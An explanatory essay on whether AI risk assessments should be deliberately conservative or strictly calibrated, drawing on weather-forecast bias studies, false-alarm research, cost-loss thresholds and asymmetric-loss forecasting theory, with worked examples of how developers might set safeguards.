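# Should AI risk assessments be deliberately conservative or strictly calibrated?

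## What do "calibrated" and "conservative" mean in a risk assessment?

An AI risk assessment is a judgement of how likely an AI system is to cause serious harm and how bad that harm would be. Companies that build the most capable systems write these assessments to decide whether a model is fit for release and what protections it needs. A calibrated assessor gives probabilities that match how often events happen, so about 20% of the events they give a 20% chance occur. A conservative assessor deliberately leans towards overstating the danger, usually because missing a real danger would be far worse than raising a false alarm.

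Suppose a developer has just trained a language model with extensive knowledge of biology, and the model might help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and release a dangerous pathogen. The developer could add software that blocks suspicious requests, vet the people who use the model for biology, and tighten security against theft of the model. These safeguards would cost money, delay the release, and turn away some biologists with good reasons for asking. The developer has to decide whether to add them.

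### From a test result to a decision

The developer begins with a dangerous-capability evaluation, a test of whether an AI system can do something seriously harmful or help someone do it. Suppose specialists write 200 laboratory-planning tasks and the model completes 80 (40%).

That 40% is not a probability of harm, because the chance of an attack also depends on how many people would try, what they could have learned without the model, and whether anyone would stop them. Testers often don't make this distinction clear. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks (standard test sets for comparing models) and found that 79% relied mainly or wholly on pass/fail proportions, which some benchmarks present as probabilities of unsafe behaviour. Only 36 of the 210 distinguish between more and less severe harms. As a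 partial fix, Yu and colleagues propose multiplying the rate at which a model complies with harmful requests by how common such requests are in real use. If a model refuses 95% of each of two kinds of request, and one kind makes up one message in 1,000 while the other makes up one in 100,000, the more common kind produces a hundred times as many harmful answers. The result still only measures harmful answers, most of which never lead to an attack.

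Somebody therefore has to turn the test result into a risk estimate. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a set of commitments for developers of general-purpose AI, asks signatories to estimate both the probability and the severity of harm. They can give anything from a word such as "moderate" to a full probability distribution, but nobody can check a word for calibration unless its author has said which probabilities it covers. Suppose the developer's assessors estimate a 1-in-1,000 chance that the model, released without the extra safeguards, contributes to mass harm within a year. This is their best estimate, the mean of what they think, and they have not deliberately adjusted it up or down.

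The developer then compares its findings with a threshold. Many company policies use a capability threshold, a level of AI ability that requires stronger safeguards. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets one close to the invented case in its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It applies to a system that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and deploy chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. A threshold can also be a probability. The action threshold is the probability of harm above which taking a precaution has a better expected outcome than going without it.

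Decision-makers may receive the reasoning about risk in a safety case or a risk report. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual process: the developer writes the case, a reviewer examines it, and a board or regulator makes the decision. The paper's sample sketch defines unacceptable risk as an annual chance of one in ten million or more of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. In a risk report, a developer states how large it believes the risks of its models are. Anthropic has committed to publishing one every three to six months, covering the risk that remains after safeguards and whether the benefits justify it, and intends these reports to be "direct, candid, and informative". A candid report could still give either a best estimate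 or a deliberately high figure, as long as the developer said which it was.

### What calibration requires

The table shows invented records for two forecasters, each of whom made 350 forecasts about a different set of events.

| Probability stated | Number of forecasts | Events that followed, forecaster A | Events that followed, forecaster B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 200 | 10 (5%) | 4 (2%) |
| 20% | 100 | 20 (20%) | 10 (10%) |
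| 60% | 50 | 30 (60%) | 20 (40%) |

Forecaster A is calibrated, while Forecaster B overstates the risk at every level, as a conservative forecaster would. An over-anxious forecaster with no policy of caution would do the same, so we can't tell from the record alone whether B overstated the risk deliberately.

Calibration is a property of a series of forecasts. One year without an incident would provide almost no evidence for or against the developer's estimate of 1 in 1,000, because an assessor who estimated 1 in 100 would also expect none.

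Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, examined ten rain forecasts from the US Weather Bureau. It rained on three of the ten occasions. A forecaster who had said "30%" every time would have been perfectly calibrated, but would not have helped anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. In its guide on the World Meteorological Organization's website, the WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research calls calibration "reliability". It uses "resolution" for the ability to sort occasions into groups where the event is more or less frequent, and "sharpness" for the tendency to give probabilities near 0% or 100%. A forecast that always repeats the long-run average has no sharpness. Similarly, a developer that assigned every model the average risk of all models could be calibrated without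 knowing which of them needed safeguards.

### The Brier score

Brier wanted to grade forecasters in a way that would not tempt them to misstate what they thought. For each forecast, his method takes the difference between the probability given to each possible outcome and what happened (1 if that outcome occurred, 0 if it did not), squares it, and adds up the squares. The score is the average of these sums over all the forecasts, where 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. The ten actual rain forecasts scored 0.19, against 0.42 for the constant "30%", so the score does reward a forecaster for distinguishing days when rain is more likely from days when it is less likely.

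For a yes-or-no event, most later users count only the gap for the event itself, which halves the numbers:

B = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − xᵢ)²

Here n is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability stated in forecast i, and xᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

Now take an assessor who believes that an event has a 20% chance, and who may report any probability r. The score will be (1 − r)² if the event happens and r² if it does not, so the score the assessor should expect is

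0.2 × (1 − r)² + 0.8 × r² = 0.16 + (r − 0.2)²

Reporting the true belief of 20% gives 0.16, reporting 40% gives 0.20, and reporting 10% gives 0.17. The squared term can never be negative, so no report does better than the honest one, whatever the belief.

The Brier score also penalizes overstating a probability by ten points as much as understating it by ten points, however much harm the event would do. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research accepts that deliberately overforecasting a rare event "may be justified" when a miss would have serious consequences, and gives fog at airports as an example. It warns that squared-error scores tend to penalize such forecasts heavily. But at the very small probabilities that matter for mass harm, the penalty is barely noticeable. An assessor who believes the probability is 0.1% and reports 1% has overstated the danger tenfold,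 yet the expected penalty for doing so is about 0.00008. A good Brier score is therefore weak evidence that someone's estimates of rare catastrophes are calibrated.

### Four places where caution can enter

The developer with the biology model can be cautious in the test conditions, in the estimate, in the threshold or in the action.

Testers could give the model laboratory software, undo the training that makes it refuse, and mark half-right plans as right. The first two choices may make the test more realistic rather than conservative, because a determined attacker might obtain the same software and get round the refusals. If so, they narrow the elicitation gap (the difference between what a test drew out of a model and what a determined user could draw out). Marking half-right plans as right is conservative, unless such plans are good enough to use.

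In the estimate, assessors who believe 1 in 1,000 could write down 3 in 1,000.

The developer could apply caution to the threshold, leaving the estimate unchanged but acting at a lower level of risk. Suppose the safeguards are worth their cost once the chance of harm passes 2 in 1,000. A cautious developer could divide that figure by three and act from 1 in 1,500. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* takes roughly this approach. Signatories first estimate the risk, then apply a "safety margin" when they judge whether it is acceptable.

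A developer could be conservative in how it acts on a result by responding more strictly than the result requires. For example, it could restrict a model that has crossed the threshold to a small group of vetted users when blocking software would have been enough. Safety cases involve a related kind of caution, since Buhl and colleagues treat a system as unsafe until someone argues convincingly that it is safe. This presumption determines what happens if the argument fails, but it doesn't change any number in the assessment.

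For a single decision, tripling the risk estimate has the same effect as dividing the threshold by three. Either change leads the developer to install the safeguards, while the unadjusted figures (an estimate of 1 in 1,000 against a threshold of 2 in 1,000) would not. But tripling the estimate changes the recorded risk, so a regulator who reads "3 in 1,000" cannot recover the original 1 in 1,000 without knowing about the factor of three. And if the assessors triple the estimate while the managers, unaware of this, divide the threshold by three, the developer acts as if the risk were nine times the assessors' original estimate.

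Measurement scientists have dealt with a similar problem. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), the standard international guide to measurement uncertainty from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, rejects an older practice in which laboratories deliberately overstated their uncertainty to avoid understating it. People who use a laboratory's result in their own calculations need the best estimate of its uncertainty, not a "safe" one, and an overstated value can lead customers to buy more expensive instruments than they need or to scrap good products. The guide does let a laboratory multiply its uncertainty by a factor to suit its users, provided that it states the factor, applies it only after a realistic evaluation, and keeps the step easy to reverse. The guide also argues that one cannot normally tell which direction of error is safe. That argument applies less well to a weapon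 that could kill thousands, because most people would say they know which error is safer in that case.

### Correcting an error and adding a margin

Some upward adjustments make an estimate better calibrated rather than more conservative. The biology model scored 40%. Suppose the developer's policy treats 55% as the sign that a model has reached the capability threshold. The developer finds that, with its earlier models, skilled users eventually completed an average of ten percentage points more of the tasks than its own testers had. It therefore raises the 40% to 50%, which is still below 55%. This is a bias correction, an adjustment for a known error in one direction.

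The developer might then add a margin of another ten points, on purpose, to guard against error in case this model is worse than the average. The figure is now 60%, and the developer puts the safeguards in place. The first ten points were based on past experience, whereas the developer chose to add the second ten. Over many models, corrected scores would turn out too high about as often as too low, but scores with the margin would mostly turn out too high.

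JCGM expects a measurer to correct for every significant known error of this kind, and notes that the correction is itself uncertain. For this model, the gap between testers and users might be two points or twenty. That uncertainty widens the range around 50% but doesn't, on its own, move the middle of the range.

Official labels do not always follow this distinction. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* requires the safety margin to allow for safeguards that someone circumvents, improvements in the model after the assessment, and tests that fail to draw out everything a model can do. If a developer knows how much such a factor leads it to underestimate risk on average, allowing for that amount is a bias correction, and only the allowance beyond it is a margin. Similarly, the "buffer" in the sample safety case from Buhl and colleagues covers a year of expected gains from better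 prompting and better surrounding software. If the safety case is supposed to hold for a year, those gains belong in the best estimate.

### The word "conservative", and the two positions

"Conservative" also has an opposite use in AI safety. Some researchers call evaluations conservatively biased when they mean that the tests understate the worst a model could do. The worst behaviour that testers find is only a lower limit on the worst behaviour possible, so reporting only what they found gives a figure that is too low. "Conservative" here means cautious about claiming that a model is dangerous. In the dispute over risk assessments, a conservative figure is one that somebody has deliberately set too high.

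Those who favour calibration think assessors should report the probability they believe, after correcting for known errors, and state how uncertain it is. They think decision-makers should then allow for a missed danger being worse than a false alarm, by acting at a lower probability or choosing a stronger precaution.

Supporters of conservative assessment think assessors should lean towards overstating the danger, because the evidence is thin and the harm from a missed danger could be irreversible. They want this caution built into the risk estimate itself, because decision makers under commercial pressure can give up any caution that is left to them.

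## Why do some weather forecasters overstate the chance of rain, and do users lose trust?

Weather forecasters publish probabilities every day, and anyone can check within hours whether it rained. Some commercial forecasters in the United States have overstated the chance of rain, which meteorologists call wet bias. This looks like building caution into the estimate itself, as supporters of conservative AI risk assessment recommend. There is good evidence that the probabilities were too high, but weaker evidence that forecasters raised them on purpose or that users trusted them less as a result.

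### The Weather Channel's record

Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, tested the forecasts of the Weather Channel, an American television network and website. Each day for 14 months from November 2004, they copied its online forecasts for 42 US locations. This gave them 169,163 forecasts of the chance of rain or snow (from here on, just "rain") between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m., made zero to nine days ahead. They compared these forecasts with hourly readings from nearby weather stations.

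In its same-day forecasts, the Weather Channel gave a 20% chance of rain 4,930 times, and it rained only 5.5% of those times. Forecasts from 40% to 90% were well calibrated, but those of 30% and below, which made up about four-fifths of the same-day total, were not. Forecasts of 100% were also miscalibrated, although a single dry day is enough to make them so.

The Weather Channel overstated the chance of rain most in the warm half of the year. From April to September its average same-day forecast was 26.2%, and it rained 17.6% of the time. From October to March the figures were 21.0% and 18.1%. Bickel and Kim may slightly overstate the same-day gap, because they collected those forecasts late in the morning and, in the eastern states, counted only rain that fell afterwards. But the next-day forecasts overstated low chances of rain in much the same way, and were 3.4 percentage points too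 high on average.

The Weather Channel also avoided forecasting a 50% chance of rain. Over the whole period, it forecast a 40% chance 12,690 times and a 60% chance 11,535 times, but a 50% chance only 3,397 times. Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, report that the company thought users would take 50% as a sign that the forecasters didn't know. But in places where it rains on about one day in five, a 50% forecast means that rain is much more likely than usual.

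### Did the bias last?

For the 2011 paper, Bickel and colleagues gathered 12.8 million forecasts for 734 US weather stations between November 2008 and October 2010. They compared the Weather Channel with the National Weather Service (the government forecaster) and CustomWeather (a San Francisco company). The table shows their next-day results beside those from 2004–06.

| Next-day forecasts | Average chance given | How often it rained | Difference (points) |
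|---|---|---|---|
| Weather Channel 2004–06, October–March | 22.9% | 21.5% | +1.4 |
| Weather Channel 2004–06, April–September | 26.2% | 19.8% | +6.4 |
| Weather Channel 2008–10, October–March | 24.8% | 21.6% | +3.2 |
| Weather Channel 2008–10, April–September | 22.5% | 21.8% | +0.6 |
| National Weather Service 2008–10, October–March | 20.1% | 21.8% | −1.7 |
| National Weather Service 2008–10, April–September | 18.9% | 22.0% | −3.0 |
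| CustomWeather 2008–10, October–March | 27.6% | 30.7% | −3.0 |
| CustomWeather 2008–10, April–September | 26.0% | 32.4% | −6.4 |

Some differences don't match the columns exactly because of rounding. CustomWeather's forecasts cover 24 hours instead of 12, so rain is more frequent in its rows.

By 2008–10, the Weather Channel's warm-season bias had almost disappeared, while its cool-season bias had more than doubled. Part of this change may be due to the different set of places. The Weather Channel's forecasts for three to seven days ahead were now too low by two to five percentage points on average.

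Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. In a 2010 conference paper on the first year of these data, Bickel and colleagues found that the Weather Channel's next-day forecasts of 20% and below were still miscalibrated, and less accurate than repeating the average frequency of rain. At higher probabilities, the Weather Channel could err in the other direction and understate the chance of rain. When it gave a 70% chance, it rained 84% of the time.

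The National Weather Service's forecasts came out too low, partly because of the study's method. Its website didn't display forecasts of 0% and rarely displayed 10%, and the researchers counted every blank as 0%. Most of its individual probabilities also failed the calibration test. For next-day forecasts in the warm season, only 10% and 90% passed, though 20% and 30% came close. With so much data, the test is very strict. A forecaster who said "20%" 10,000 times would fail if it rained on 21.1% of those occasions. The National Weather Service still forecast better than The Weather Channel. In the cool season, the squared error of its next-day forecasts was 47% lower than that of always forecasting the average frequency of rain, compared with 42% lower for The Weather Channel.

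More recent evidence is thinner. Which?, a British consumer organisation, reports in *What a rain cloud really means on weather apps* that apps on average rated rain more likely than not 17% of the time, while it rained only 12% of the time. Which? treats this as overestimation, but a calibrated app could produce the same figures. Suppose an app gives a 60% chance of rain on 17% of occasions and a 2% chance on the rest, and both probabilities are correct. It will then rain on 0.17 × 60% + 0.83 × 2%, or about 12%, of occasions.

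### Was the bias deliberate?

In a passage from *The Signal and the Noise* (2012) that a reader quoted on Econlib (2014), the American statistician and writer Nate Silver attributes wet bias, the tendency to overstate the chance of rain, to what audiences notice. People who expected rain are pleased to get sunshine, but people whose picnic ends in an unforecast shower blame the forecaster. The most direct evidence for this motive is a remark in a magazine article by Silver, which Curry (2012) excerpts in *The weatherman is not a moron*. Bruce Rose, a former vice president of the Weather Channel, told Silver that if its forecasts had "zero bias in precipitation", the company would "probably be in trouble".

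Rose had also explained the company's methods to Bickel and Kim, who thought the bias at low chances of rain could instead be a by-product of its forecasting software. The Weather Channel's forecasters did not edit probabilities directly. They changed a description, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", and a program then made the smallest change to the probabilities that would fit the new words. Any chance up to 29% counted as dry, and the program seems to have treated all such chances as nearly equivalent. If so, the bias began as an error and not as a conservative choice, although a company that benefited from the error would have had little reason to fix it.

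The eight-day forecasts are also evidence that human forecasters weren't the only cause of the overstatement. They rarely adjusted forecasts more than six days ahead, but in 2004–06 the eight-day forecasts were 5.2 points too high on average, the same as the same-day forecasts. The seven-day forecasts, which also came straight from the computer, were 1.5 points too low.

Silver drew on data from Eric Floehr, whose company, ForecastWatch, checks the accuracy of weather forecasts. Its post *Best Sellers* (2019) describes Floehr's finding that the Weather Channel and AccuWeather regularly overstated the chance of rain, while the National Weather Service came closer to the actual frequency. The post gives no figures. Silver claimed that most commercial forecasts lean towards rain. The 2011 paper, which Floehr co-wrote, supports a narrower claim, because the average forecast from CustomWeather,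 also a commercial forecaster, was too low at every range from one to fourteen days.

An older study, *Verification of Public Weather Forecasts Available Via the Media* (Brooks, Witt and Eilts, 1997), followed two media outlets in Oklahoma City for 14 months and also found that both understated the chance of rain. When they gave a 0% chance, it rained about 12% of the time. If audiences punish missed rain as Silver describes, that pressure did not stop these outlets from understating the chance of it.

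The most striking figures about local television come from a much smaller source. Graph Paper Diaries' *The Signal and the Noise Chapter 4* (2016), a blog post on Silver's book, reports that when forecasters gave a 100% chance of rain, it rained about 98% of the time for the National Weather Service, 92% for the Weather Channel and 68% for local stations. The last figure matches a study of Kansas City stations that Silver cites. The World's *Bad weather* (2013) recounts that this study grew out of a fifth-grader's school assignment. She and her father recorded the ten o'clock news on every local network for seven months, or only about 210 evenings, and probably few of those had a forecast of 100%. A forecast of 100% can only err by being too high, so the dry days could reflect overconfidence as easily as caution.

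### Undoing a known bias

Suppose a caterer puts up a tent whenever the chance of rain is above 10%, and the Weather Channel gives a same-day chance of 20%. Bickel and Kim found that the actual chance is 5.5% on such days, so a caterer who knows this won't put up the tent. One who takes the forecast at face value will put it up every time and need it on only about five or six of every 100 such days, because the forecaster has added caution that the caterer didn't choose.

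To correct the forecasts, the first caterer needs the forecaster's record at each probability level. Taking 14.5 points off every forecast would fix the 20% forecasts but turn a well-calibrated 60% into 45.5%. Corrections also go out of date. A user who had learned by 2006 to take six points off next-day summer forecasts would have made them too low by 2009. Somebody who has heard only that "forecasters exaggerate" may discount the National Weather Service's figures, which were already slightly low.

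Bickel and colleagues doubted that many users would know how to make such corrections. The University of Washington's *People's misperceptions cloud their understanding of rainy weather forecasts* (2009) quotes researchers who found that many people misunderstand the number itself, thinking a 20% chance means rain over 20% of the area or for 20% of the time.

If a forecaster triples every small probability, a user can correct for it by dividing by three. But the Weather Channel's editing tool seems to have lumped different small probabilities together, which even a user with the full record can't undo. Suppose a forecaster announces a 20% chance of rain on 100 days, but really believes the chance is 2% on 75 of them and 16% on the other 25. It will rain on about 5.5 of those days, so a well-informed caterer treats each 20% forecast as 5.5% and never puts up the tent. With the original numbers,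 the caterer would have put it up on the 25 riskier days.

### What false alarms do to trust

Few studies have looked at whether overstating the chance of rain reduces trust in forecasters. *That's not what my app says* (2024), a public survey about weather apps, found that people who thought an app was more accurate also trusted it more. But most respondents did not count a rain forecast as wrong if it rained nearby, even when they stayed dry. Many users may therefore never notice if an app modestly overstates the chance of rain.

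There is more research on warnings, where a false alarm is easier to notice. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, asked volunteers to decide over many simulated nights whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost money, and failing to salt on a freezing night brought a large penalty. The volunteers saw a forecast of the overnight low and advice on whether to salt, and the experimenters varied how often that advice was a false alarm. People made worse decisions when the rate of false alarms was very high or very low. Slightly lowering the rate did not significantly change how often they followed the advice or how well they decided. Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast improved both.

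*Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* (2012) describes three earlier experiments in which the same researchers used the road-salting task and found a similar result. Volunteers who saw probabilities trusted the forecast more and made better decisions than those who saw only a temperature. Advice without probabilities did not improve decisions, but advice and probabilities together gave the best results. The volunteers were playing a game with small stakes, so the experiments are better evidence of how people use numbers than of how they behave when a tornado is coming.

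Field studies of tornado warnings disagree. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. After allowing for other differences between the tornadoes, they found more deaths and injuries in areas where a larger share of past warnings had been false alarms. When that share was one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between areas), expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries 14% to 32% higher. However, Simmons and Sutter did not observe whether people had ignored the warnings.

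Using survey data, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) found in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take protective action. Residents' impressions of the false-alarm rate did not follow the actual rate in their county, which makes it harder to explain the result as a loss of trust. But in another survey study, *False Alarms and Missed Events*, Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) found that people who thought tornado warnings were less accurate trusted the National Weather Service less, and that people with less trust were less likely to say they would act on a future warning.

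*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found no such effect in a survey of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States, when about three-quarters of US tornado warnings were false alarms. A county's actual false-alarm rate did not predict whether people took protective action, and those who believed false alarms were more common were more likely to take it. Together, these studies suggest that false alarms may reduce people's response to warnings, but not reliably, and that people can keep responding to a warning service even when most of its warnings are false alarms.

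This evidence also counts against low warning thresholds. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who warns people whenever the chance of a tornado passes 10% will still give mostly false alarms. People who hear only the warning can't tell whether the forecaster exaggerated the danger or chose a low threshold. If they hear that the chance is 15%, they know the tornado probably won't come and have less reason to feel misled when it doesn't. The road-salting experiments fit this explanation, since volunteers followed advice more often when they could see the probability behind it.

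Fear of losing trust can also lead forecasters to leave out their uncertainty. In April 1997 the National Weather Service predicted that the Red River would rise to 49 feet at Grand Forks, North Dakota, where the levees could hold back 52 feet. According to Silver's article, as excerpted by Curry, the errors in past flood forecasts implied about a 35% chance that the water would go over the levees. The forecasters published only the 49 feet, and later told researchers they had worried that the public would lose confidence if they admitted any uncertainty. The river reached 54 feet, and the flood damaged or destroyed more than three-quarters of the city's homes. The single estimate was of little use to people mainly concerned with the worst case. If the forecasters had published the 35% figure, the city might have raised its flood walls with sandbags.

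### How far the comparison with AI goes

A patient user can detect the Weather Channel's wet bias in a few months. Of 30 days with a same-day forecast of 20%, about six would be wet if the forecasts were calibrated, but the Weather Channel's record implies one or two. It gave that forecast on more than a quarter of days, so a user would see 30 of them in less than four months. Nobody could detect from experience that the developer of the biology model had reported a risk of 3 in 1,000 while believing it was 1 in 1,000, so the developer would have to tell users about the margin. Even a thousand such models, each used for a year, would produce only about three disasters at the reported risk and one at the risk the developer believed.

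Telling users about the margin in a risk estimate is at least practical, because a risk report has few important users. The Weather Channel's website had more than 20 million visitors a month in 2008, ranging from commuters to caterers, and no single margin could have suited them all. An AI risk estimate mainly serves the developer's own managers, its board, and perhaps a regulator. They can read both a best estimate and a margin, and ask how the assessors arrived at each. This weakens the common objection that conservative estimates confuse people. It also weakens the case for conservative estimates, because a small group of professionals can apply its own margin more easily than millions of television viewers can.

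The commercial incentive that Silver describes would lead a broadcaster to exaggerate the chance of rain, but it could lead an AI developer to play down a danger. A forecaster who overstates the chance of rain loses nothing, since the only harm is the viewer's minor inconvenience of carrying an umbrella needlessly. An AI developer that overstates a danger may have to pay for extra safeguards and delay its own product. Wet bias is therefore poor evidence that AI developers, left to themselves, would err on the side of caution.

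False alarms are also harder to identify in AI than in weather forecasting. Carrying an umbrella has no effect on the rain, so a dry day counts against a forecast of 100%. If a developer adds safeguards to a model after a warning and no attack follows, the safeguards may have prevented one, or there may never have been any danger. Critics and supporters of the warning can therefore still disagree about whether it was a false alarm.

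## If missing a danger costs far more than a false alarm, should the estimate be raised?

When missing a danger would be far worse than a false alarm, a developer should act at a lower probability of harm, but that doesn't mean its assessors should report a higher probability. The main exception is when choosing the number to report is the same as choosing what to do.

### The action threshold

Suppose a developer's new model is good at finding flaws in software, and criminals might use it to shut down a water company. Safeguards for the coming year would cost $1 million and would prevent the attack, which would do $200 million of damage. The developer pays for the safeguards whether or not anyone would have attacked. Without them, the expected loss is the probability of an attack multiplied by $200 million. Call the probability p, the cost of the precaution C and the loss it averts L. The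 precaution is worth taking when

p × L > C, or p > C/L

Here C/L is 1/200, so the action threshold is 0.5%.

Now suppose the assessors are calibrated and put the chance of an attack at 0.2%. The developer should then do without the safeguards, because they would cost $1 million and avert an expected loss of $0.4 million. Over 1,000 such decisions, it would spend $1 billion to prevent about two attacks, which would have done $400 million of damage.

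The 0.5% threshold already accounts for a miss costing 199 times as much as a false alarm. A miss costs $199 million more than having had the safeguards, while a false alarm wastes $1 million. If the two errors cost the same, the developer should act only when an attack was more likely than not. The difference in cost lowers the threshold from 50% to 0.5%.

Weather forecasters have used this reasoning since the 1920s. In *Predictability and economic value*, Richardson, of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, sets out the derivation and collects values of C/L from studies of real decisions, including 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for protecting orchards, and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. With a ratio of 0.125, a highway authority should grit the roads when the chance of ice exceeds 12.5%, even though the gritting will usually turn out to be unnecessary.

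If the attack would do $1 billion of damage instead of $200 million, the threshold drops to 0.1%, and the same 0.2% estimate now justifies the safeguards. The assessors have learned nothing new about how likely the attack is, so they have no reason to change their number. (They would have a reason if a bigger prize attracted more criminals, but then they would be responding to evidence about attackers.)

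Safeguards that only partly work raise the threshold. If they would stop 60% of attacks, they avert an expected $120 million of the $200 million, and the threshold becomes 1/120, or about 0.8%. Concern that a safeguard will miss some attacks is therefore a reason to look for a better one or delay the release, but not to install the imperfect one at a lower probability.

### Counting the same caution twice

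The assessors might feel that 0.2% doesn't convey how bad an attack would be, and multiply it by five. Their managers, who also know how bad it would be, might separately cut the threshold from 0.5% to 0.1%. The table shows how likely the assessors must actually believe an attack is before the developer installs the safeguards.

| Who adds caution | Developer acts when assessors believe more than | Equivalent loss from an attack |
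|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.5% | $200 million |
| Assessors only | 0.1% | $1 billion |
| Managers only | 0.1% | $1 billion |
| Both | 0.02% | $5 billion |

With both adjustments, the developer acts as if an attack would cost $5 billion, a figure nobody in the company believes. If the assessors think the chance is 0.05%, they report 0.25%. That is well above 0.1%, so the managers spend $1 million to avert an expected loss of $0.1 million.

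The managers may have chosen 0.1% because they had counted deaths as well as repairs and concluded that the true loss was $1 billion. In that case their threshold was right, and the assessors' factor of five led them to act on risks below it. An assessor can avoid this only by knowing what the managers have already allowed for, or by leaving the estimate alone.

### One number for two users

An estimate may also reach people with different amounts at stake. Suppose the developer publishes a calibrated estimate that criminals using its model have a 0.6% chance of breaking into a typical medium-sized organisation within a year. A water company and a clothing retailer can each buy protection for $1 million. A break-in would cost the water company $1 billion and the retailer $50 million, so protection is worth buying when the chance of a break-in is above 0.1% for the water company and 2% for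 the retailer. At 0.6%, only the water company should buy it.

Raising the estimate could help only a user who had not worked out the right threshold. Suppose neither organisation has done so, and both ignore any risk of 2% or less. To get the water company to act, the assessors would have to publish a number above 2%. But then the retailer would act too, paying $1 million to avoid an expected loss of $0.3 million. The assessors would do better to publish 0.6% and explain how each reader can work out a threshold.

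Richardson recommends that forecasters supply calibrated probabilities and that each user act when the probability exceeds their own cost-loss ratio (C/L). He adds that forecasters can usually correct biased probabilities by relabelling them to match past frequencies. This correction isn't possible for rare attacks because their record is too short.

### When a biased number is the best report

Some people need a single number for an uncertain quantity and can't use a probability. Statisticians call this number a point forecast. If errors in one direction do more harm than errors in the other, the best point forecast may differ from the mean, and economists have worked out by how much.

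Suppose the developer employs people to review suspicious conversations with the model. The assessors expect about 1,000 such conversations a day, with a standard deviation of 200 and a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. Each conversation that nobody has time to review costs $90 in expected harm, and each unused review slot costs $10. How many reviews a day should the developer plan for?

An extra place is worth adding as long as the chance of needing it times $90 is more than the chance of not needing it times $10. The company should keep adding places until there is a 90% chance that they will be enough, which happens at about 1,260. In general, if each unit of underestimation costs a and each unit of overestimation costs b, the best number to give is the one the outcome has an a/(a + b) chance of staying below. This number is a quantile of the distribution, in this case the 90% quantile.

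In *Prediction with a Generalized Cost of Error Function*, Granger (1969) derived the adjustment for unequal linear costs like these. For more complicated costs, he suggested adding a constant to the ordinary forecast, which he thought useful though not optimal. In *Optimal Prediction under Asymmetric Loss*, Christoffersen and Diebold (1997) showed that the best adjustment usually varies with how uncertain the forecaster is.

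One of their two main examples is LINEX loss, in which errors in one direction become costly exponentially and errors in the other only about linearly. If x is the true value minus the reported value, the loss is

b × (e^(ax) − ax − 1)

When a is positive, underestimates are the costly errors. If the forecaster's uncertainty follows a normal distribution, the expected loss is lowest when the report is

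mean + a × variance / 2

Suppose assessors must give one score, out of 100, for how much of a cyberattack a skilled criminal could complete with the model's help. Their mean is 50 and their standard deviation is 20, so the variance is 400. With a = 0.1, underestimating by 20 points is about four times as bad as overestimating by 20, and for errors of 40 points the ratio is about 16. The best score to report is 50 + 0.1 × 400/2 = 70. If better tests halved the standard deviation to 10, the margin above the mean would shrink from 20 points to 5.

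This is a reason not to use a fixed margin, even when some margin is right. Christoffersen and Diebold found that a margin suited to average uncertainty can do worse than no margin at all when uncertainty is low. Suppose the developer always adds 20 points, but has tested one model so thoroughly that the standard deviation is only 5 points. The best margin for that model is 1.25 points. By their formulas, adding 20 points gives nearly nine times the expected loss of adding nothing.

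These results are the best mathematical support for conservative estimates, but they assume that the size of the loss depends directly on the number reported. In the staffing example, the company hires enough people for 1,260 reviews because the assessors wrote 1,260, so their report effectively decides the staffing level. A finance department that wants to know how many conversations the team will review over a year can't use 1,260. It needs the whole distribution, or at least a clearly labeled number.

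Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, argues that forecasts should ideally be probability distributions. Anyone who must ask for a single number should tell the forecaster either how they will score errors or which feature of the distribution to report, such as the mean or a particular quantile. He simulated 100,000 forecasts of a volatile asset price to show what happens when neither is specified. One forecaster knew the process that generated the prices and always gave the true mean. A "pessimist" always forecast 0.05. The pessimist had a slightly lower average absolute error (0.96 against 0.97), because that measure rewards forecasts near the median and the median price was far below the mean. The informed forecaster had a much lower average squared error (5.07 against 7.61), because that measure rewards forecasts near the mean.

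A request for "your best estimate of the danger" is similarly ambiguous, since one assessor may give a mean, another a median, and a third a high quantile out of caution. Asking for the probability of an attack avoids this ambiguity because, as Gneiting points out, the probability of an event is the mean of a variable that equals 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Asymmetric loss can justify planning for 1,260 reviews when you expect 1,000, but it can't justify saying the probability of an attack is 1% when you believe it is 0.2%.

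Conservative numbers can still be checked if forecasters define them as quantiles. Over many forecasts, the outcome should exceed a 95% quantile about 5% of the time. But some popular measures of bad outcomes are harder to check. Gneiting proves that no scoring method can reliably reward forecasters for honestly reporting the average of the worst 5% of outcomes, a common measure of risk in finance.

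### Declaring that a model has crossed a threshold

AI developers often ask their assessors for a yes-or-no verdict on whether a model has reached a capability threshold, instead of a probability. Suppose the assessors think there is a 10% chance that it has. Neither answer expresses that belief, so they have to choose the one with the lower expected harm. If a wrong "no" does 19 times as much harm as a wrong "yes", they should answer "yes" whenever the probability is above 5%.

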